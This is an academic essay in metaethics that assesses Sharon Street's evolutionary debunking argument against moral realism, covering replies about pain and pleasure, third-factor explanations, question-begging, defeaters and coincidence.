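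Skarsaune thinks the errors would spread to beliefs about other people. If someone's pain gives her no reason to avoid it, it is hard to see how it could give the rest of us a reason to spare her. We would then be wrong about why we should not torture people, and about why army cooks should try to make the food taste good. So if P is false, many, perhaps most, of our normative beliefs are false.

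Realists therefore have to accept that if P is false, many or most of our normative beliefs are probably false. Skarsaune replies that this is no objection to realism, because he has just argued that the conditional is true, and implying something true doesn't count against a theory.

An antirealist could accept the conditional and still think she is better off. If what is good for us depends on our attitudes, and nearly all of us dislike pain on reflection, there is little danger that pain is not usually bad. The realist has to allow that pain might not usually be bad, whatever we think about it. Skarsaune accepts that realism brings a greater risk of error than antirealism, and points out that some people become realists because they think antirealism makes error too unlikely. His argument by cases establishes what the realist should say in each case, but not how likely each case is.

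### Influences that do not work through pleasure

Even if P is true, selection may have shaped our beliefs in other ways, and those might have misled us. Skarsaune finds three tendencies in Street's paper that seem unrelated to pleasure and pain: returning good for good and ill for ill, admiring altruists, and treating outsiders worse than members of one's own group. He argues that these influence us less strongly, because people manage to reject them. Christian ethics rejects returning ill for ill, Nietzsche and some of his followers reject the admiration of altruism, and most people Skarsaune knows reject favouring the in-group. Hardly anyone manages to reject the belief that starving or having broken legs is bad. He thinks that even ascetics who welcome pain usually do so because they expect it to benefit the soul, not because they think it good in itself.

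The comparison is suggestive, but three examples of rejection are weak evidence of how strong a tendency is. Many people who have read the Sermon on the Mount still want revenge. Street also lists the judgement that we have greater obligations to our own children than to strangers. This is about as hard to give up as the judgement that pain is bad, but P does not support it.

Skarsaune admits that this part of his case is inconclusive. It depends on how strong and wide-ranging evolution's influence has been, which is partly an empirical question, and on how much scepticism a realist should tolerate before giving up realism. He also leaves aside political and economic influences on our values, which may have been no better at leading us to the truth. He does not need to settle these questions, because he claims only that Street has not ruled out moral knowledge for realists.

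### Street's Pain Dilemma

Street foresaw that realists would appeal to pain. Pain seems bad by its very nature, and evolution explains why we feel it when something damages our bodies, so a realist might hope to have found an independent normative truth that fits easily with biology. Street replies with a second dilemma, about what pain is. She asks whether the realist accepts that a sensation is a pain only if the creature that has it unreflectively takes it to count in favour of doing whatever would avoid, lessen or stop it.

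If the realist rejects the condition, it is possible to have a pain and like it. Street imagines a patient with a broken leg who takes a miracle drug and comes to enjoy the sensation in the leg. He still has good reasons to let the leg heal, since he needs to walk. But the realist must say that the sensation *itself* gives him a reason to stop it, however much he enjoys it, which Street finds implausible. The Darwinian dilemma also returns. If creatures could have enjoyed the sensations that go with breaking bones, we need to explain why we do not. The obvious answer is that creatures who sought out those sensations would have left few descendants, and this explanation makes no reference to whether the sensations are bad.

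If the realist accepts the condition, then a sensation is a pain partly because of the creature's attitude towards it. Street compares this to Romeo being Juliet's beloved only because she loves him. After surgery or medication, some patients report that they have the same sensation as before but it no longer bothers them. On this view, the sensation is no longer a pain. The badness of pain then depends on an evaluative attitude, so it is not independent in the way realists believe. Street thinks a parallel argument applies to pleasure. If she is right, Skarsaune cannot use P to defend realism.

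Skarsaune answers that the argument runs together four states of mind:

- disliking a sensation, or feeling distress at it;
- feeling a motivational push to make it stop;
- believing, or something close to believing, that one has a reason to make it stop;
- believing, or something close to believing, that it is bad.

Street words her condition in terms of reasons but explains it in terms of motivation. In her criticism, she treats a realist who rejects the condition as denying that we must *dislike* pain, but a realist who accepts it as admitting that we must take pain to be *bad*. Skarsaune argues that neither of the two belief-like states is necessary for pain, since animals without concepts can be in pain. Dislike may well be necessary, but realists never claimed that value is independent of what we like and dislike. Parfit, for instance, holds that a sensation is painful partly because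 we dislike having it. Nagel seems to accept that pain involves an involuntary wish to be rid of it, and still treats its badness as a model case of objective value.

Skarsaune therefore proposes to define realism as the view that normative facts are independent of our *beliefs or judgements*. On this definition, a realist about pain holds that someone in pain who judges that it is not bad is mistaken, except in unusual cases where the pain really is not bad. Street had said that her own definition was only how she would use the word. Skarsaune objects that, if Street's definition covers likes and dislikes, her argument about pain has no actual opponents.

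Street's own discussion of Hitler gives this reply some support. She allows realists to say that Hitler's depravity depended on his attitudes, since he would not have been depraved if he had valued peace, as long as the standard by which those attitudes make him depraved is independent. A realist can likewise say that a sensation is bad because someone dislikes it, and that the standard connecting dislike with badness does not depend on what anyone thinks of it. The cases differ somewhat, because we are judging Hitler's attitudes themselves, whereas the sufferer's dislike is directed at the sensation whose value is in question. But Street needs to explain why that difference should make someone who holds this view of pain an antirealist.

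Skarsaune's definition also has a problem, since it seems to count as realist some views that Street had good reason to exclude. On Railton's account, for example, a person's good depends on her informed desires but not on her judgements about value, so the account seems realist by Skarsaune's definition.

The choice of definition matters less for P itself. Our likes and dislikes may determine which things are pleasant, but on Skarsaune's account they do not determine whether pleasure is good. If pleasure is good, that is an independent normative truth, and Street can still ask how we could know it.

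## Do the replies assume what they need to show? (2008 to 2026)

From "Reply to Copp" (2008) onwards, Street's main objection to the bridge premises is that they are among the normative beliefs that selection helped to give us. In her view, Copp assumed a large body of views about how to live and then observed that evolution pushes people towards those same views. In a passage Berker quotes, she complains that such an account "merely trivially reasserts the coincidence" between evolved beliefs and independent truths without explaining it.

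Street developed the objection in "Objectivity and Truth: You'd Better Rethink It", a reply to the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin. The paper was published in 2016, but the blog Philosophical Disquisitions discussed it in July 2010, in a series of posts that included *Objectivity and Truth* (2010). As she reads him, Dworkin accepts that if causes have led us to true normative beliefs, we were lucky. She compares a realist who stops there to someone who insists that she has won the New York lottery, when her only reason for thinking so is that she entered.

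Hopster (2019), in *Striking coincidences*, explains why Street thinks the odds are so poor. We can imagine creatures who value counting blades of grass, or clasping their hands, above everything else. Realists say that such creatures would be mistaken. Street argues that realists thereby admit we might have had any of countless coherent outlooks, nearly all of them false.

### A hundred species

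An invented case makes the objection easier to assess. Suppose that a hundred intelligent species live on different planets, and that each evolved to regard one thing as the only thing worth pursuing for its own sake. For one species it is the survival of its young, for another the size of the hive, for another the defeat of rivals. Philosophers on every planet know their own biology and argue in the same way:

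1. Selection favoured beliefs that promote X.
2. X is the one thing worth pursuing for its own sake.
3. So the beliefs that selection favoured tend to be true.

The first line is true on every planet. The second lines contradict one another, so at least ninety-nine of the hundred species have a false bridge premise. A species with a false premise can give this explanation just as easily as a species with a true one, and evidence that is equally likely either way does not change a probability. A visitor who gave each species a one-in-a-hundred chance of being right should not change that estimate after hearing its explanation, and a philosopher who began 90 per cent sure of her own premise should still be 90 per cent sure at the end.

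The case therefore supports part of Street's charge, namely that a third-factor explanation adds no support for its own bridge premise. The case does not show how confident anyone should have been in that premise to begin with, which is the subject of most of the later dispute.

The species also disagree more sharply than real third-factor theorists need to. Enoch says only that survival is somewhat good, and many of the hundred species could accept that. But Horn points out in *Evolution and the Epistemological Challenge to Moral Realism* that this claim rules out little. Survival could be somewhat good even if we all had a duty to sacrifice ourselves for the beauty of nature, or if excruciating suffering were a greater good than survival. Enoch needs further normative premises to exclude such views, and Street can question those too.

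### What realists answer

Parfit thought Street was asking for something impossible. He imagined a despot who orders someone to show that a clock is right without assuming anything about what time it is. Nobody could do it, but that would not show the clock was wrong.

Berker extends the point to all our basic faculties. We cannot show that perception, introspection, induction or deduction is reliable without relying on that same faculty at some point. Berker thinks this problem may have no satisfactory solution, but it is no worse for normative judgement than for the rest. The problem also does not depend on evolution, because we could still ask what makes our basic normative judgements reliable if the evidence for evolution turned out to be a hoax, or if we had all come into existence five minutes ago.

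Realists also dispute the odds. We give lottery tickets equal chances because we know a random draw picks the winner, but no draw settled whether agony is bad. Someone who considers "agony is good in itself" as likely as "agony is bad in itself" has already set aside everything she believes about value. If she keeps those beliefs, she will think it very unlikely that hand-clasping is the highest good. Street can reply that those beliefs are the ones in question. The realist can then ask why learning about evolution should make someone drop all of them at once, before she has any reason to think they are false.

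Hopster thinks realists need a theory to justify better odds, and describes several candidates. Micah Lott, for example, argues that truths about how human beings should live depend on what kind of creature we are, so grass-counting was never a serious possibility for us. Cuneo and Shafer-Landau argue that basic moral truths are conceptual truths, so anyone who denies them has a faulty grasp of the concepts. That would improve the odds for anyone who has the concepts, but as Hopster says, it does little to explain why we came to have them.

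Berker's most ambitious argument is that Street's own view fails her test. She defends Humean constructivism, on which, roughly, I have conclusive reason to do something if I judge that I do and the judgement does not conflict with anything I judge more deeply. Such judgements mostly make themselves true, whatever caused them, so there is no luck to explain. But this works only for judgements about my own reasons. On Street's view, your reasons depend on your judgements, so my judgements about your reasons do not make themselves true. Street's explanation also assumes constructivism, which is itself a claim about what gives people reasons, so she needs to say why she may assume it when Copp may not assume the society-centred theory.

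Street answers that constructivism does not rest on any particular values, because an alien with entirely different values could arrive at it by the same arguments. Berker replies with one of Street's own examples. Beth judges that she has conclusive reason to eat a bowl of chili and conclusive reason to live a long and healthy life. She does not know that the chili contains peanuts, to which she is fatally allergic. Street says that the deeper judgement takes precedence, and that depth depends on how strongly Beth holds a judgement and how central it is to her outlook. But people could disagree about how to weigh strength against centrality without misunderstanding what a reason is, so the rule seems to need its own normative support.

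Berker's reply makes it hard for Street to reject third-factor explanations merely because they contain a normative premise. It does much less to show that realists know their premises are true. If realists and constructivists are in the same position, both may lack normative knowledge, as Berker allows.

### The comparison with perception

Street denies that her standard would also undermine perception. She contrasts two arguments for trusting our eyes, Account A and Account B. In Account A, someone says that there are six chairs, a laptop and a table in front of her, that evolution gave her the capacity to judge this, and that the capacity must therefore be reliable. In Account B, she says that objects of this size can injure, feed or eat us, so creatures that detected them accurately tended to leave more descendants, including her.

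Both accounts rely on perception, since we learned about evolution through our senses. Street calls Account B "ultimately" question-begging but still a good reason to trust our eyes. She calls Account A "trivially" question-begging and says the same of third-factor explanations.

Berker thinks that third-factor explanations are more like Account B, because they too combine several particular claims to explain why a faculty is reliable. He also denies that Account B is any better than Account A. Suppose we find a book of unknown origin about an undocumented period of history. Halfway through, we read that people carefully checked books of this kind and destroyed the inaccurate ones. This passage gives us no reason to trust the book.

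The book example makes Account B look weaker than it is in one respect. Research that relies on the senses could have shown that accurate perception was useless to our ancestors, and it has exposed many illusions. We have some reason to trust a faculty that passes a test it could have failed, though not enough to answer someone who suspects that all experience is a dream. Moral judgement can also fail a similar but less demanding test. Many people reject favouritism towards their own group even though selection probably encouraged it. If we had found, on reflection, that nearly everything selection encouraged was worthless, no third-factor explanation would have been available.

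The second, more important difference is that in Account B accurate perception spread *because* it was accurate, whereas third-factor theorists concede that the truth of our moral beliefs did nothing to spread them. A biologist with no view about what is good could accept everything these theorists say about selection and still have no idea whether the beliefs it favoured are true.

### Are the premises already defeated?

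Horn builds his argument on this difference. He grants that moral judgements, like perceptual ones, start with some justification, and asks whether they keep it once we learn where they came from. In his main example, God tells you that a demon, not external objects, has caused all your perceptions, but does not say whether the demon means to deceive you. You might notice that your experiences fit Newton's mechanics, insist that Newton's mechanics is roughly true of large objects, and infer that most of the perceptions the demon gives you are accurate. Horn finds this inference unconvincing, and he seems right.

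Horn thinks that the information about the demon defeats your perceptual beliefs, since it rules out the explanation that you have them because they are true and gives you no reason to think that they turned out true in some other way. He argues that what we know about evolution does the same to moral beliefs, if they are meant to represent independent truths. What we know about evolution doesn't defeat perceptual beliefs in this way, because our best explanation of how the senses evolved also supports their reliability.

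A realist will say that the bridge premise is a reason to think that our moral beliefs turned out true. Horn answers that we have lost our justification for the premise by the time we need it. Whether Horn is right depends partly on what a defeater is. Externalists hold that whether information defeats a belief can depend on facts the believer may be unaware of, such as whether the process that produced the belief is reliable. If survival is good and selection did push us towards the truth, an externalist might say that the bridge premise keeps its justification. Critics have replied that a third-factor explanation works only if this kind of externalism is correct, and that even then, moral realists would not meet the necessary conditions.

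Horn also argues that debunkers cannot show that selection pushed us *away* from the moral truth. To do so, they would need a list of moral truths to compare with our beliefs, and anyone who had such a list would have no cause for scepticism. So debunkers should claim only that, if realism is true, we cannot tell whether most of our moral beliefs are false.

Dyke puts the charge another way in "Bad bootstrapping", accusing third-factor theorists of bootstrapping, which means using a source's own outputs to show that it is reliable. A driver might read her fuel gauge, conclude that the tank is half full, and note that the gauge is right again. If she did this every day for a year, she would record no errors but would still have no evidence that the gauge works. Bhogal, in *What's the Coincidence in Debunking?*, lists Dyke among those who side with Street, and Berker, Copp and Katia Vavova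 among those who think that at least some third-factor replies are legitimate.

A third-factor theorist does better than the driver in one way, because she also uses evidence from biology, which does not come from moral judgement. But that evidence shows only what selection favoured. Her evidence that it is *good* still comes from moral judgement, just as the driver's evidence about the tank comes from the gauge.

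In *The Epistemology of Evolutionary Debunking*, Koon (2021) develops the underlying thought into the principle that beliefs lose their justification if the balance of independent evidence suggests that the faculty producing them is unreliable. The faculty's own outputs do not count as independent evidence. Koon adds that, if moral realism is true, we should presume our moral sense unreliable on learning that it was probably selected for something other than true belief, unless a faculty with a sounder origin gives us reason to trust it. Vision does not need this support, because selection favoured accurate sight.

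Koon supports this with a story about aliens called the Transarcturians, who resemble us except that they refuse to enter certain large forests. They explain that the forests are forbidden, and are surprised that anyone needs to ask why. Scientists from Earth find lead underground and infer that the forests once lay over radioactive thorium, which damaged the aliens' eggs and sperm. Selection therefore favoured an aversion to these places, and the aliens experience the aversion as an obligation. Koon thinks that once they hear this, they can no longer rationally believe that the forests are forbidden.

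A Transarcturian could offer a third-factor reply: selection made us avoid places that once held thorium, such places are forbidden, and so our beliefs tend to be true. Few people on Earth would accept it. But the Transarcturians also have an ethics much like ours, so they can ask whether anything else they value gives them a reason to stay out of the forests. If we set aside all our moral beliefs at once, we have nothing comparable to check them against. Koon thinks this is why moral beliefs are in trouble. Someone who agrees with Berker will say that no basic faculty should have to pass such a test, and Koon's example does not settle which of them is right.

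### Is the match still a coincidence?

Bhogal lets realists assume that their moral beliefs are true, because anyone who wants to explain why beliefs match the facts may begin by supposing that they do. He objects instead that two things can have a common explanation and still match by coincidence.

In one of Bhogal's examples, a boy throws two balls, which collide in mid-air and fly onto two balconies. Each lands on a piano and strikes the high A. The collision helps to explain both notes, but it is still a coincidence that they are the same. We can explain the match only by describing the path of each ball. Bhogal contrasts this with a discovery by the eighteenth-century doctor John Arbuthnot, who found that more boys than girls had been born in London in each of 82 years. We could try to explain every birth separately, but the pattern also has an explanation. Selection favours equal numbers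 of males and females at maturity, and boys die more often in childhood, so more boys are born.

Bhogal concludes that a match is a coincidence when its best explanation only repeats the explanations of the particular things that match. He thinks third-factor explanations are like this. They explain why I believe I should feed my child and why I should in fact feed my child, but add nothing about why the two agree.

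This is a strong objection to Enoch, who admits that nothing explains why selection favors something good. Hopster adds that killing the offspring of rivals and cheating one's group can also promote survival. Enoch therefore has to explain why, of all the beliefs that would have helped us survive, we mostly hold the true ones.

The objection is weaker against Skarsaune, who can explain why the rust-lickers' beliefs about their own good would be true whatever they had evolved to enjoy. Wielenberg can similarly say that anyone able to believe that she has rights has them. But neither explains why we were right about pleasure or the basis of rights, so Bhogal can repeat his question about those more basic beliefs.

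Other debunkers have asked whether a justified belief needs an explanatory link to the fact believed. Daniel Korman and Dustin Locke, whose work Bhogal discusses, considered the principle that I should give up a belief if I think it neither explains the fact nor is explained by it. They rejected it because of cases such as one in which I see a fire in the fireplace and believe that smoke is coming out of the chimney. Neither the smoke nor my belief caused the other, but I am justified because the fire accounts for both.

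A weaker principle would also accept a common explanation of the belief and its truth, which third-factor theorists seem able to give. Recent critics argue that they cannot give one for basic moral truths. The goodness of survival may explain why it is good to feed a child. But if the goodness of survival is a *basic* moral truth, nothing further explains it, so no third factor can explain both that truth and our belief in it. The belief in the basic principle is then defeated, along with the beliefs that rest on it. A realist could object that nothing further explains why contradictions are never true, and that nobody gives up believing it for that reason. She would still have to show that basic moral principles are more like logic than like the Transarcturians' rule about forests.

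### Could every species be right?

The lottery comparison assumes that the hundred species contradict one another. A reply to Street in Timothy Williamson's *Good as Usual* (2025) casts doubt on this assumption, at least for some naturalists. Street had classed views such as Richard Boyd's, on which two communities could mean different things by "good", as antirealist. According to Clarke-Doane's *Comments on Williamson's Good as Usual* (2026), Williamson answers that both communities could still be stating mind-independent truths. If each of the hundred species used "good" for whatever it had evolved to pursue, all hundred could be right without luck.

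Clarke-Doane accepts Williamson's point about truth but argues that it leaves a practical problem. Suppose we ought to kill one person to save five, but another community has a similar concept, "ought-twin", and we ought-twin not to kill the one. We could know both facts and still have to decide whether to kill. Learning which property our word "ought" picks out would not help. A naturalist who avoids the lottery in this way gets true beliefs easily, but still has to say why we should act on our truths rather than the other community's. The answer would suit Enoch even less, because he thinks that normative truths are there to guide our decisions.

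### Arguing without asserting the premise

Skarsaune seems to have the best chance of escaping the charge of question-begging, because he never asserts that pleasure is usually good and pain usually bad, the claim he calls P. Street can accept his two conditionals, about what follows if P is true and what follows if P is false, without granting any normative belief she has challenged. Horn discusses a similar argument, but the utilitarian he imagines asserts that pleasure is good.

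This helps Skarsaune only to a limited extent, as some made-up figures illustrate. Suppose that our beliefs about our own good have a 90 per cent chance of being mostly true if P is true, and 10 per cent if P is false. Someone who is 95 per cent confident of P should then be 86 per cent confident that these beliefs are mostly true. Someone who sets aside all her normative beliefs and gives P a 1 per cent chance should be about 11 per cent confident. Skarsaune's two conditionals are the same for both people, and give neither of them a reason to change her estimate of P. Any of the hundred species could make a parallel argument about the value it favours, and its conditionals might be just as sound.

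But Street cannot reach her conclusion from the conditionals either. To show that realists should expect most of their normative beliefs to be false, she has to show that they should think P improbable. Almost everyone who has been in pain thinks it was bad, and selection would probably have made us think so whether or not it was true. That may be a reason to give this agreement less weight as evidence for P, but it is not evidence that P is false.
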